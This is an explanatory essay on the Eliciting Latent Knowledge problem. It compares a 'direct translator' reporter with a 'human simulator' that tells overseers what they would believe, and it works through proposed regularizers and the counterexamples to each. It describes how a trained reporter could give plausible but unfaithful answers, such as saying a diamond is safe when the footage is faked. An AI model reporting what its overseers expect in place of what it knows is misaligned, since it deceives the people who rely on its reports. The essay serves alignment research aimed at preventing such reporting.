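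BLEU, a common score for explanations, can favor an explanation that suits one person over one that is valid for any learner. It measures how closely an explanation's wording matches one that a person wrote. Hase and colleagues point out that if the right answer to a question is A and the model says B, an explanation of why the answer is A scores higher than an explanation of why the model said B. The score therefore rewards ignoring the model where it differs from the human, and so does training a reporter on a labeler's confident mistakes.

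Explanations may be unfaithful to the model even when they help people do their work better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights look sensible, so they perform better, even though every highlight misrepresents which words the model relied on. This objection applies most strongly to tests in which the learner tries to get the right answer, and less to simulation tests, in which the learner tries to predict the model's output, right or wrong.

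Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgments of an interpretation nor human answers to the underlying task. Anyone who could judge whether an interpretation is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the interpretation. Human answers to the task only show what the model should have done. They also argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that plausibility should not be a goal at all, and that pursuing it is an ethical issue.

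The simplest form of ELK training breaks these rules completely, because the labeler's grades are the only signal. One would expect this training to produce a human simulator. Its answers are as plausible to the labeler as a reporter's could be, because they are always the answers she would have reached herself. When she is mistaken and the predictor is not, the reporter is unfaithful to the predictor. For example, z may record that the diamond is gone while the reporter answers that it is still there. When she is right, the reporter's answers are true, although it may have reached them without using the predictor's knowledge. Language models that researchers train to describe another model's internal activations in words can also give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

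Jacovi and Goldberg would nonetheless object to ARC's way of arguing, because they consider it unproductive to reject a method over one counterexample. In their view, every interpretation is an approximation and so must fail somewhere. They prefer to judge how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. By that standard, the human simulator could rate as highly faithful. If its labeler were wrong in one case in 10,000, it would agree with the direct translator 99.99% of the time.

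That figure isn't reassuring for the vault, because future cases there would not resemble the training cases. When the search selects plans for good-looking footage, mistakes that were very rare in training can become common among the selected plans. ARC's narrow standard also doesn't treat every approximation as a failure. A graded measure suits a model that people use on familiar inputs, but in the vault it would need to cover the plans the search might find.

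### What a criterion takes from the human

A test can exclude human judgment and still depend on a human. A test might use a person's verdicts, meaning her conclusions about particular cases. It might use only her concepts, such as what she means by "diamond" and "in the room", and leave open whether the diamond is in the room tonight. Or it might use nothing human. ARC doesn't make this division itself, but its examples fit it.

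| What the criterion uses | Example | When another learner takes her place |
|---|---|---|
| Her verdicts | The loss on the labeler's answers | The result can change if the newcomer draws other conclusions |
| Only her concepts | In the Game of Life, checking an answer about an object against the pattern of cells that makes it up | The result stays the same if the newcomer has the same concepts |
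| Nothing human | The Shannon information that an answer contains about the grid | The result stays the same for every learner |

The direct translator needs the labeler's concepts because its task is to put the predictor's knowledge into her terms. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case in which those terms are faulty. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party. The overseers explain such outbreaks by miasma, and the pattern they have noticed has a real basis, so the AI should tell them that miasma was present. But if a terrorist poisoned the ten guests, the overseers might still conclude that it was miasma, and the AI should then use their concept without agreeing with their conclusion.

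Whether an answer is good can therefore depend on the learner's concepts. Suppose Alice asks Bob to pick a number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an explanation if the overseer cannot understand such machines. An overseer who did understand them could ask about them and should get a different answer. But suppose a machine has replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers facts, and he names Paris as the capital of France. The reporter would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it in school, because the overseer has her own explanation of how people recall facts.

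The labeler's model of the world, M, contains both her concepts and her way of drawing conclusions with them. The direct translator, t, depends only on the concepts in M, while the human simulator, h, depends on all of M. If a colleague with the same concepts draws different conclusions from the same footage, replacing the labeler with that colleague changes h but not t. The direct translator's answers are fitted to the labeler because they use her concepts, but her opinions don't make them true or false.

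Concepts and verdicts may not be so easy to separate. In a Bayes net, much of a node's meaning lies in its connections to other nodes, so someone who changes enough of her conclusions about miasma may end up with a different concept of it. Christiano and colleagues would not accept the miasma case as a clear failure of a training method, because the overseers' model of miasma is not detailed enough to settle what would be true of it. The diamond case is easier, because two people can disagree about whether the diamond is in the room and agree entirely about what it would mean for it to be there. The distinction is firm enough for the narrow questions that ARC cares about, but it weakens as the questions become more theoretical.

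A remaining practical difficulty is that people generally teach a concept by giving examples, and a labeler who marks an example as "diamond in the room" is giving a verdict.

### Two questions with the same answers in training

Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on the online reference site Arbital, had already described how teaching by example can go wrong. In his example, someone holds a glove in front of an AI's webcam and presses a button to mark it as a positive instance. The AI is supposed to learn a goal about gloves, but it could instead learn a goal about images that look like gloves, and achieve it by showing the webcam a picture of a glove on a monitor. Every button press fits both concepts. Christiano and colleagues think the page discusses essentially the same counterexample as the human simulator.

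The following argument extends Yudkowsky's point from goals to questions, though it comes from neither him nor ARC. For a question q, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", let w(q) be the question "What would the labeler conclude about q from this footage?"

1. Whenever the labeler is right, q and w(q) have the same answer. Correct labels therefore fit both questions equally well.
2. The human simulator gives the true answer to w(q) in every case, including those in which a hacked camera deceives the labeler.
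3. Suppose a test checks only whether the reporter's answers are true according to the predictor. If the predictor models the labeler accurately, the human simulator passes as an answer to w(q), just as the direct translator passes as an answer to q.
4. To reject the human simulator, the test must also establish that the labeler meant q. Comparing answers with z does not establish this.

If the argument works, faithfulness to the predictor is not enough, because a perfectly faithful reporter can still answer a different question from the one it was asked.

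The argument should claim only that the misreading w(q) survives the labels, which rule out most other strange readings of q. Otherwise it might seem to prove too much. A reporter that always says "yes" answers "Is two plus two four?" truthfully, but nobody would call that a difficulty for theories of honest reporting, and the labels rule that reporter out the first time the right answer is "no".

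A better objection is that faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, concerns the model's reasoning and not just the truth of the answers. A human simulator that runs its own copy of the labeler's inference reports reasoning that the predictor never did. A test that could detect this would reject the simulator without deciding what q means. This objection is correct and limits the argument, but it does not apply to a reporter that uses the predictor's own model of people, as in Christiano's earlier work. Such a reporter reads off what the labeler will say, which the predictor has in fact worked out. To reject that reporter, a test of the reasoning needs to know which part of the predictor the question is about, which again means knowing that the labeler meant q.

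The predictor may already know what she meant. ARC's informal criteria for knowledge include a full grasp of how people use the relevant words. A predictor with that grasp could predict that she would say "the diamond" if asked whether she meant the diamond itself or her opinion of it. So the predictor may well contain the information that separates q from w(q), but training does nothing to make the reporter use it. Adding her reply to the training data doesn't help, because the human simulator can reproduce that reply too and leave its other answers unchanged.

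The labeler could also ask the reporter both whether the diamond is there and whether she would think it is. When the camera shows a diamond that is gone, the direct translator will answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The human simulator will answer "yes" to both, because she believes both. But the direct translator also answers "yes" to both whenever the diamond is safe. So if both answers are "yes", she can't tell whether she has a direct translator and a safe diamond or a human simulator and a missing one.

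Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* suggests a test of behavior for the version with goals. The algorithm must pursue the real thing even though it could spoof its own senses or make fake objects. An experimenter who controls a small simulated world could see whether it had passed. But the experimenter needs an independent view of that world, and in the vault the owner's view is in doubt.

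It may still be possible to tell q and w(q) apart, since they are different computations even where they give the same answers. A criterion could try to favor the right one by looking at how large or fast the reporter is, what it reads inside the predictor, who can use its answers, or whether those answers are consistent. Each criterion raises two questions. What does it take from the labeler? If she were replaced by someone with the same concepts but different conclusions, would it still prefer the direct translator to a simulator of the new labeler, even where the new labeler is wrong?

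## Telling the reporters apart by size, speed and fit to one predictor

Labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, but the two are different programs, and one may be larger or slower than the other. A regularizer tries to exploit a difference of that kind. It adds a penalty to the loss L(r) on the labeler's answers, so that training minimizes

J(r) = L(r) + λR(r)

Here R(r) is a measured property of the reporter r, such as its size, and λ is a positive number that weights the penalty. In ARC's pseudocode λ is 0.1. If the labels contain no errors, L(t) = L(h), so the reporter with the lower R has the lower total, whatever the value of λ.

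The size of λ matters once the labels contain errors. The labeler who got five of 10,000 labels wrong gives the human simulator an advantage of 0.0005, so the direct translator scores better only if λ(R(h) − R(t)) is larger than that. But raising λ too far would favor a reporter that answers "yes" to everything, because such a reporter is tiny and fast.

### Penalizing complexity

The human simulator needs the labeler's whole model of the world, including how her concepts relate to one another, and a procedure for doing inference in it, so that it can answer as she would. The direct translator needs only the functions that find her concepts in the predictor's latent state, so one might expect it to be smaller. Christiano and colleagues therefore first consider a penalty on complexity, meaning how much it takes to specify the reporter. Their pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the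 squares of the reporter's parameters. They don't dwell on this choice because they think essentially all complexity measures have the same weakness.

Engineers could try to widen the gap by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. A translator that just has to say where the diamonds are needs only a few of the labeler's concepts, while a simulator still needs all of her model to answer that question well.

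The problem is that the simulator's size depends only on the labeler's model, while the translator's size also depends on the predictor. For example, one predictor might represent a room in terms of rigid bodies, and its successors might use molecules, then atoms, then fields. To report how many people are in the room, the translator may need more elaborate functions at each step to get from the predictor's variables to "people". The simulator stays the same because it uses only the predicted video. Christiano and colleagues concede that this progression isn't realistic and couldn't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But it only has to continue until the translator is larger than the simulator. They add that existing deep-learning models look complicated enough inside that translating them may already be a complex task.

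### Both reporters in the Game of Life

The Game of Life example is precise enough to compare the two sizes. In it, the predictor's latent state gives a probability P(c) to each possible history c of the grid. To compute these probabilities, the predictor starts with all the histories that obey the rules, discards those whose cell counts contradict the observations, and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1.

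The people in this world reason in the same way about histories of objects. They recognize five definite kinds:

| Kind | Live cells | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column, faster than D |

They call anything else "active" if its count rises and falls at random, or "stable" if it does nothing. They also know how objects arise. For example, an active region decays into an A on 5% of steps and emits a D on 2%. Given a record of counts, they discard every object history that doesn't fit it, which leaves a probability H(s | counts) for each remaining history s.

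With these symbols, the two reporters' methods become formulas. Let pattern(k) be the arrangement of live cells that makes an object of kind k. The direct translator gives the probability that such an object is at place x at time τ as

t(k, x, τ) = Σ_c P(c) · 1[c has pattern(k) at x at time τ]

The human simulator averages the people's own probabilities instead:

h(k, x, τ) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_s H(s | counts(c)) · 1[s has k at x at time τ]

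The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Christiano and colleagues assume that, in these formulas, only the table of patterns and the people's theory of how objects behave take much space to specify. If the objects get bigger, so that a D is a spaceship of thousands of cells, the table grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to record each one. The people's theory grows more slowly, because a larger spaceship is still one kind of object with a size, a speed and an origin.

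Some invented numbers illustrate where the two sizes might cross. Suppose each of the five kinds consists of n cells, and the translator needs one bit per cell plus 1,000 bits for the search. Suppose the simulator needs 50,000 bits for the theory and the inference, plus 100 log₂ n bits because larger quantities take more digits to write down.

| Cells per object (n) | Direct translator: 1,000 + 5n bits | Human simulator: 50,000 + 100 log₂ n bits |
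|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,500 | 50,664 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 50,997 |
| 10,000 | 51,000 | 51,329 |
| 100,000 | 501,000 | 51,661 |

The lines cross at about 10,070 cells. A complexity penalty selects the translator below that point and the simulator above it, even though the questions and the right answers stay the same.

Linear growth is itself a pessimistic assumption. If a large spaceship consists of a small part repeated many times, the translator can store the part and a rule for repeating it. The translator might even store no patterns and instead find them by running the rules and searching for whatever behaves like a D, which would make it small but very probably hopelessly slow.

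### Penalizing computation time

The human simulator has to run inference through the labeler's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider penalizing or capping the time a reporter takes.

Translation can also be slow when the predictor is large, for example if the latent state has 10¹³ nodes and almost any question requires a little work on many of them. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern with the grid, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. ARC assumes that people's observations get coarser as the objects they observe get bigger. If so, the work of matching object histories to observations grows more slowly.

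I would put less weight on this half of the example than on the half about size.

ARC assumes that obtaining the counts takes little computation. Counting live cells means reading every cell, so this is reasonable only if the predictor has already done the counting, as it must to output its forecast. Even if the simulator's running time grows more slowly than the translator's, the translator might stay faster at any realistic size, because the simulator as written goes through all possible object histories for every history of the grid.

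The translator also has an advantage in time that it lacks in size. A reader of the report asked whether reusing the predictor's work wouldn't reduce a reporter's complexity as well as its running time. Christiano replied that the saving in complexity has a fixed ceiling. Write C for a reporter's size and T for its running time:

C(h) − C(t) ≤ C(h)

T(h) − T(t) ≤ T(h)

The translator can save at most the simulator's entire size or running time. The simulator's size is that of the labeler's model, which doesn't change when the predictor grows. Its running time is how long inference in her model takes, which can rise with the difficulty of the questions and the power of the available computers. So a big enough predictor eventually cancels any advantage the translator has in size, but an advantage in time might grow with the predictor.

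Whether it does depends on the training questions. If exact inference in the labeler's net were feasible, T(h) would also be constant, and translation would again be slower for a large enough predictor. Exact inference isn't feasible in general. For instance, nobody can read a well-encrypted message off a video. But the predictor probably can't read it either, and a question that neither reporter can answer doesn't help tell them apart.

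The useful questions are ones whose answers the predictor has already had to compute, that take long inference from the footage, and that the labeler can still answer correctly. In a hypothetical case, the labeler reconstructs a robber's route through the vault from faint shadows, using a month of computation. The translator reads the route from z, while the simulator has to repeat that computation or find a shortcut, which is a real danger. Christiano and colleagues say that the dataset would have to make translation an efficient way to gain speed, with no other change to the simulator saving more time.

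They consider this counterexample much more hopeful than their earlier ones, and can't rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage. Checks for consistency across many inputs are one possible source of hard questions.

Another reader objected that the "human" in the human simulator has already learned everything she can with AI help. If more computing power allows a bigger predictor, it also allows better helpers, so the simulator should grow too. Christiano agreed that this applies to size as well as time, and gave two reasons for emphasizing time. He thought it plausible that people could keep generating harder computations, whereas there may be a fixed limit on how complex the best human-discoverable picture of the world can be. He also pictured the helpers sharing their parameters with the predictor, so they would add little complexity beyond the predictor's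 own. Computing time is easier to supply, because training needs relatively few high-quality labels and people can use enormous amounts of computation on each one. He saw these as differences of degree and did not hold the view strongly.

### How complicated translation can get

Abram Demski, who won one of ARC's prizes for a different proposal, thought the complexity argument went too far, because if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, no training process can find it and ELK is intractable. He therefore looked for a definition of the predictor's knowledge that would limit the work required. He distinguished three levels, listed here from hardest to easiest.

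At level 3, the predictor counts as knowing anything that one could infer from its internal activity. If that activity represents how a row of dominoes stands, the reporter must be able to report how they will fall. This definition errs on the safe side, since a reporter that knows too much is not a danger, but meeting it could require unlimited simulation.

At level 2, the predictor knows only what a slightly different version of it could report. Someone who owns a book describing a sorting algorithm can use the algorithm when she needs it. Someone who owns an encrypted copy can't, although the same information is there. Demski's provisional definition concerns a program that reads the record of the predictor's computation and returns two bits. The first indicates whether the program can settle some fact X in this case, and the second gives the value of X. If the program has length K and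 running time T, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of X when the first bit is "yes" and

K + log T < L

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a length plus base-2 logarithm of running time of 20 + 10 = 30, so it establishes L-knowledge for any L above 30.

The definition is too generous because a program could recognize a single situation and return a stored answer for it, and so "know" almost anything once L is large enough. It is also too strict, because it excludes a program that is right 95% of the time. Demski also noted that a translation can be quick to run but intractable to find.

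Level 1 addresses that last problem by requiring the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagined a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but whose predictions all agree with ordinary chemistry. In some sense she knows the chemistry, but she doesn't know that she does. Deception requires knowing that one could tell the truth, so a method restricted to level 1 might prevent deception and avoid the harder searches. Demski had no formal definition of this level, and expected that its safety guarantee might be weaker.

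Christiano replied that he had never meant translation to be arbitrarily complex compared with the predictor. A reporter might, for example, have 0.1% of the predictor's complexity and still grow without limit as the predictor grows. If "knowledge" covers only what the predictor uses to lower its loss, he saw some hope that the translator never needs to be more complex than the relevant part of the predictor plus a term for the labeler's model. Training the two together would then take little more computation than training the predictor alone.

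That hope is open to question, because a predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter would then have to compute that itself, and some questions need much longer computations. Even if Christiano is right, his answer shows only that the search for a translator is tractable. If the simulator has a fixed size of 10 million and the translator is 0.1% of the predictor's size, the translator is larger than the simulator once the predictor passes 10 billion. A complexity penalty would then pick the simulator, which is the wrong reporter, even though ELK would be tractable.

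### Penalties that ignore the predictor

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argued more generally that, in the worst case, no method can find the direct translator if it chooses among reporters without considering the predictor. Two predictors may forecast identical footage even though only one represents the fact that a screen now stands where the diamond was. The direct translator for the predictor that does not represent the screen may be a human simulator when attached to the other. A method that chooses the same reporter for both is therefore wrong for one of them.

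One reader objected that a translator built for one predictor and attached to another should produce gibberish, not the labeler's opinions, so the labels would eliminate it. That is true of most translators, but a slightly different version of the claim holds. A single simulator h fits the labels with every predictor that presents its footage in the same format, because h reads only the footage. If reporters are ranked by size, smallest first, only finitely many come before h. But there is no limit to the number of ways a predictor could organize its knowledge, and different ways require different translators, so for all but finitely many of them the translator ranks behind h.

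Training many reporters and searching among them for an unusual one may also fail to find the translator. The human simulator can be modified in exponentially many ways to behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and each modified version may be more likely to emerge than the translator.

This argument applies only partly to a time penalty, since h takes longer on harder questions, and people could supply harder questions for bigger predictors. Penalties based on which parts of the predictor a reporter reads also depend on the predictor, as do penalties on reporters that fit too many predictors.

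### Penalizing a reporter that fits many predictors

A translator resembles a dictionary for one particular language. To tell whether the diamond is in the room, it might test whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th, and that test is meaningless if those nodes stand for something else. The human simulator needs only the nodes for the video, and works equally well if everything else in the predictor changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest adding a penalty such as

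log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

to a penalty on size or time.

Nobody can count those predictors directly, so the pseudocode estimates how hard it is to find one. It searches for the least complex predictor with which the reporter's answers still look right to the labeler. If p is the real predictor and p\* the one that the search finds, the penalty is roughly

S(r) = C(r) + C(p) − C(p\*)

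The penalty is the reporter's own complexity plus whatever complexity remains in the predictor once the reporter is given. A reporter is therefore penalized less when its parameters help to specify the predictor. A dictionary reveals a good deal about the language it translates, while a description of the labeler reveals very little about that language.

Suppose the predictor has size 1,000, the translator 600 and the simulator 300. Suppose also that the translator works only with predictors of size 800 or more, and the simulator works with any predictor of size 100 or more.

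| Reporter | C(r) | C(p) − C(p\*) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 600 | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | 800 |
| Human simulator | 300 | 1,000 − 100 = 900 | 1,200 |

The translator wins here although it is twice as large as its rival, which neither of the simpler penalties could guarantee.

ARC's counterexample is a reporter that first checks which predictor it is attached to. If it finds the expected one, it simulates the labeler, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. The log of the number of predictors it works with is therefore log 1 = 0, the lowest possible. The check adds little computation, so a time penalty doesn't rule it out either. A size penalty might, because the reporter has to contain a description of the predictor to check against, but that description can be short. A predictor that models every atom may have an immense number of nodes but only a few laws, just as the Game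 of Life has the same three rules on a grid of any size.

With the formula for S(r), the simulator doesn't even need to check. Its penalty is at most C(h) + C(p), and the translator's is at least C(t), so the simulator wins whenever

C(h) + C(p) < C(t)

If the predictor in the example had size 50 instead of 1,000, the simulator's penalty would be at most 350 and the translator's at least 600. Christiano's hoped-for bound on translators would make such cases rarer, but it might not rule them out, because it includes a term for the labeler's model that could be larger than C(h).

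A realistic predictor may be more complex than this because it has to model people, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the added complexity helps the translator. Both reporters fully describe how the labeler answers questions, so both get the same credit for specifying that part of the predictor. The translator still has to make up for its extra size by helping to specify the rest.

Two entries in ARC's contest proposed also penalizing a reporter if a small modification could make it work with many predictors. This would penalize the bad reporter, because removing its check leaves an ordinary human simulator. ARC responds with an obfuscated version that entangles the check and the simulation so that they can't easily be separated. Adapting this version to other predictors would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch, so the stronger penalty would not detect it, and it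 could still be simpler than the translator.

Unlike a penalty on size or running time, this one depends on the labeler's judgment, because a reporter "works well with" a predictor if the reporter's answers look plausible to her given the predicted footage. A labeler with different opinions would accept different pairs of predictor and reporter, so C(p\*) and the penalty could change. The plausibility test also has to be fairly demanding. Otherwise the search could return a predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen, and almost any reporter would look fine with it.

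### Training reporters in sequence

Several contest entries proposed training a series of gradually more powerful predictors p₁, p₂, …, p_N with reporters r₁, r₂, …, r_N, so that no reporter has to be learned from scratch on a large, alien predictor. They would penalize the complexity of each change from one reporter to the next instead of the complexity of the final reporter. If p₁ is simple enough, translation may be the simplest way to answer, so r₁ might be a direct translator. After that, a small update keeps the reporter translating, while switching to simulation requires a whole model of the labeler.

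Suppose, with invented numbers, that each update to the translator takes 2 million bits and that a simulator takes 30 million. After 100 updates the translator has grown by 200 million bits, and an ordinary complexity penalty would have favored the simulator long before then. A penalty on changes favors the translator every time, because each update takes only 2 million bits against the simulator's 30 million. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among optimistic machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

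The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one predictor might track cells and another might track gliders, the D objects of the earlier table, with no obvious intermediate between them. The series of predictors can still change smoothly, because a new predictor could run both methods and average their forecasts, giving the new method a weight of 1% at first and more later. Its reporter can't change as smoothly, because it needs an entirely new set of functions to translate the new method as soon as that method appears. If those functions take 50 million bits and a simulator takes 30 million, adding the simulator is the smaller change.

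The result is probably a hybrid that translates the information the predictor represents in the old form and simulates the labeler for the rest. Whether it reports a theft might then depend on which form the predictor used to represent the robber.

A predictor that used both methods might learn to translate between them internally, turning gliders into cells when it needed more detail, and a reporter could build on that translator. The Alignment Research Center replies that its counterexamples already assume translation is more complex than either method. The counterexamples then need only the small further assumption that the predictor would gain more by using the same bits to improve the new method, until that method replaced the old one.

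### When the labeler changes

Measuring a reporter's size or speed requires no input from the labeler, and anyone who counts a given reporter's bits will get the same number. But the penalty is meant to compare two reporters, and the human simulator contains a model of the labeler, so the result can depend on who she is.

A complexity penalty measures a reporter's size the same way whoever the labeler is, but which reporter it selects can depend on the labeler. For example, two labelers might mean the same thing by "the diamond is in the room" and label every training case correctly. The first is an engineer who considers dozens of ways someone could have faked the footage, and simulating her takes 90 million bits. The second believes whatever the camera shows, and simulating him takes 5 million. The direct translator takes 40 million bits for either labeler because it uses only the concepts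 they share. The penalty therefore selects the translator if the engineer did the labeling and the simulator if the credulous man did. It is worse for the penalty to fail with labelers who are easy to simulate, because they may also be the easiest to fool.

The same holds for speed, but because the credulous labeler reaches conclusions quickly rather than because his model is small. The sequence of reporters is a little less vulnerable, because a translator already in place only has to be easier to keep than to replace. But a credulous labeler makes it easier to replace, too.

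Some entrants proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that training could instead produce a simulator of a later evaluator in the series. If that simulator is smaller and faster than the translator, nothing in the training favors the translator, and the later evaluator may still miss some kinds of tampering.

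Of these penalties, the one on time comes closest to favoring the translator for a reason that doesn't depend on how large the models happen to be. The translator uses work the predictor has already done, while the simulator repeats work the labeler would do, and this difference remains however large the predictor becomes. But the penalty would favor the translator reliably only if the work of simulating the labeler kept growing faster than the work of translation, and nobody has shown that it does.

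Gao suggested that translators may stay small in practice if predictors come to use concepts much like ours. He thought this more plausible for language models, since human concepts are built into the text they learn from, but he had become less optimistic about it, partly because he expects such models to think in rather alien ways despite communicating in language. Any convergence on human concepts must end at some point, because with unlimited resources the best predictor would do something like simulating every air molecule. Even if experiments showed translation getting easier as models grow, it might get harder again before models become powerful enough to be dangerous.

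## Telling the reporters apart by what they read inside the predictor

A human simulator's size and speed depend on which human it simulates. But every plain human simulator gives the same answers in situations that look alike, whether the labeler is skeptical or credulous. The direct translator can give different answers in those situations because it reads the latent state z.

An experimenter could check for this without consulting the labeler. Because the predictor samples z from a distribution, she could draw many states from one opening and one sequence of actions, and collect pairs of states with the same footage. If a reporter's answers differ within a pair, it is not a plain simulator of any human.

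### Rewarding answers that differ

Some entrants in ARC's contest proposed a regularizer based on this difference. The Alignment Research Center describes versions that reward a reporter when its answers are hard to predict, or when they are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. One way to write such a reward is as the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the answer once someone has seen the footage:

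H(r(q, z) | o(z))

For a plain human simulator this is always 0.

But a bad reporter can earn the reward by using z as a random seed, a list of numbers used only to make an arbitrary choice. It computes the labeler's probabilities from the footage as before, uses z to pick one of the worlds she considers possible, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers now vary between states with the same footage, but the variation may have nothing to do with the diamond.

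Suppose the diamond is gone in 10% of the states that produce a certain piece of footage. The translator's answer then has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the labeler would put the chance of a theft at 50%, the random-seed reporter answers "no" half the time. Its answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the reward favors it over the translator. The random-seed reporter loses little or nothing on the training labels, because the labeler labels only the questions she is confident about, and a random pick from her beliefs nearly always agrees with her on those. ARC adds that where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, simulation with a random seed is also much simpler and faster than translation.

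So different answers within a pair rule out a plain simulator but don't show that the reporter is translating. Identical answers count against a reporter only if the two states differ in the fact being asked about. If they differ only in where the robber goes after he leaves, an honest reporter will give the same answer about the diamond for both. The experimenter would already need a way to translate z to know which pairs should get different answers.

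The check can also miss a reporter that reads the predictor's forecast of the labeler's reply. That forecast might depend on something outside the footage, such as how tired she will be, so the answers could vary within a pair even though the reporter only gives her opinion.

### Penalizing late variables

Other proposals are based on which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. The predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the predicted footage. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious if a reporter depends on the last variables, which they call "downstream". The translator should be able to read where the diamond is from earlier variables, which the predictor computes before the footage.

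One proposal is to let the reporter choose which activations (the numbers inside the predictor) to read, and to penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating the predictor's work itself.

Suppose the predictor computes the night's events in chronological order. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and hours later the screen rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage, because the labeler's conclusion depends on whether a clue appears in it.

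In the counterexample, the robber rigs the camera before he decides whether to steal the diamond. He makes the camera always show the diamond, leaves no trace that a person could notice, and will steal it only if he can do so undetected. Once he has rigged the camera, the labeler is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. If the predictor computes the rigging at step 100 and the theft at step 300, a reporter that only has to predict the labeler's belief can stop at step 100 and answer that the diamond is safe.

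This reporter needn't be a pure simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that looks for any argument that the diamond will be in the room or that the labeler will think so, and stops at the first one it finds. In a very large predictor, each further variable takes so much work that a long search is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of letting the reporter stop early. Training can produce such a reporter if the shortcut ever saves work on the training cases.

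How early it can stop depends on the labeler. If she would notice a flicker when the robber rigs the camera, what she will believe isn't settled until the predictor has computed whether there will be a flicker. A credulous labeler's belief is settled sooner, so the shortcut saves more computation.

### Limiting how much the reporter reads

Several prize-winning entries limited the number of activations the reporter can read, or penalized the reporter if another model, called a reconstructor, could predict the footage from the same activations. The entrants hoped that a small, well-chosen part of z would give the reporter information about the diamond without revealing what the camera shows.

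The rigged camera also defeats these proposals if the reporter chooses its activations case by case, because it sometimes takes fewer activations to determine what the labeler will believe than what is true. The reconstructor has the same weakness. For example, an activation showing that the robber left no visible trace might settle the labeler's belief about the diamond while revealing little else about the picture.

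Engineers could instead fix a small set of activations in advance for each question. This might work in the Game of Life, where the cells around a place at a given time determine whether an object is there. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a predictor may have no such local structure. It might keep a list of claims about the world in an internal language, and where it stores the claim about the diamond could depend on the order in which it noticed other facts. A reporter that can read only fixed positions then couldn't answer most questions. If engineers let it search for the claim, it would again be choosing activations case by case.

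Another option is to train many reporters on random subsets of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. ARC replies that such subsets may be extremely rare if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation. Suppose translation needs 1,000 particular activations, simulation needs 10 others, and each subset has a 99.9% chance of including any given activation. Then 37% of subsets (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) allow translation, and 99% of those also allow simulation. If the information needed for simulation is also present in two other places, the share of subsets allowing translation that don't allow simulation falls from 1% to about one in a million. Including fewer activations would make simulation harder but would soon make translation nearly impossible. With a 99% chance of including each activation, only about one subset in 23,000 allows translation.

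### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal to compress z before the reporter sees it. A separate model, the compressor, turns z into a summary from which a reporter can answer a large set of questions S. Training either makes the summary as small as possible or penalizes the compressor if a reconstructor can recover the footage from the summary. Without the footage, it would be hard for the reporter to predict what the labeler would conclude, so answering honestly might be its best strategy.

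The compressor still sees everything, which is a problem because it could run the labeler's inference on the footage itself. It could then calculate how probable she would consider each combination of answers to S, and encode the answers with a code fitted to those probabilities. In an optimal code, a combination with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one she gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one she gives 1/1,000 takes about 10. The summary is then as short as it can be and reveals only what follows from the answers, but those answers are the labeler's and include all her mistakes.

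This summary is also shorter than any that would help a translator, because it omits everything in z that means nothing to the labeler. However, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is not sure that a compressor could compute it, since the most direct method would go through every possible world. ARC grants that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder, and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate a human in others. The counterexample works only if some method can approximate the best code with little computation, which is an extra pessimistic assumption.

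### Requiring continuous answers

Sam Marks, another prizewinner, proposed requiring the reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a screen that plays the camera a recording of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two camera frames.

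Hardly anything has changed in the vault between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator answers almost identically. The human simulator reports a theft in the first nine and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A regularizer could look for such jumps by taking pairs of nearby latent states and penalizing

|r(q, z₁) − r(q, z₂)|

for questions whose answers ought to vary smoothly, such as the position of an object.

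This relies on a measure of how much the world has changed, and the distance between two latent states may be a bad measure. A predictor that describes the world in sentences can reverse a fact by inserting the word "not", which changes the latent state only slightly. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly between neighbouring states, and a simulator's answers might change more smoothly.

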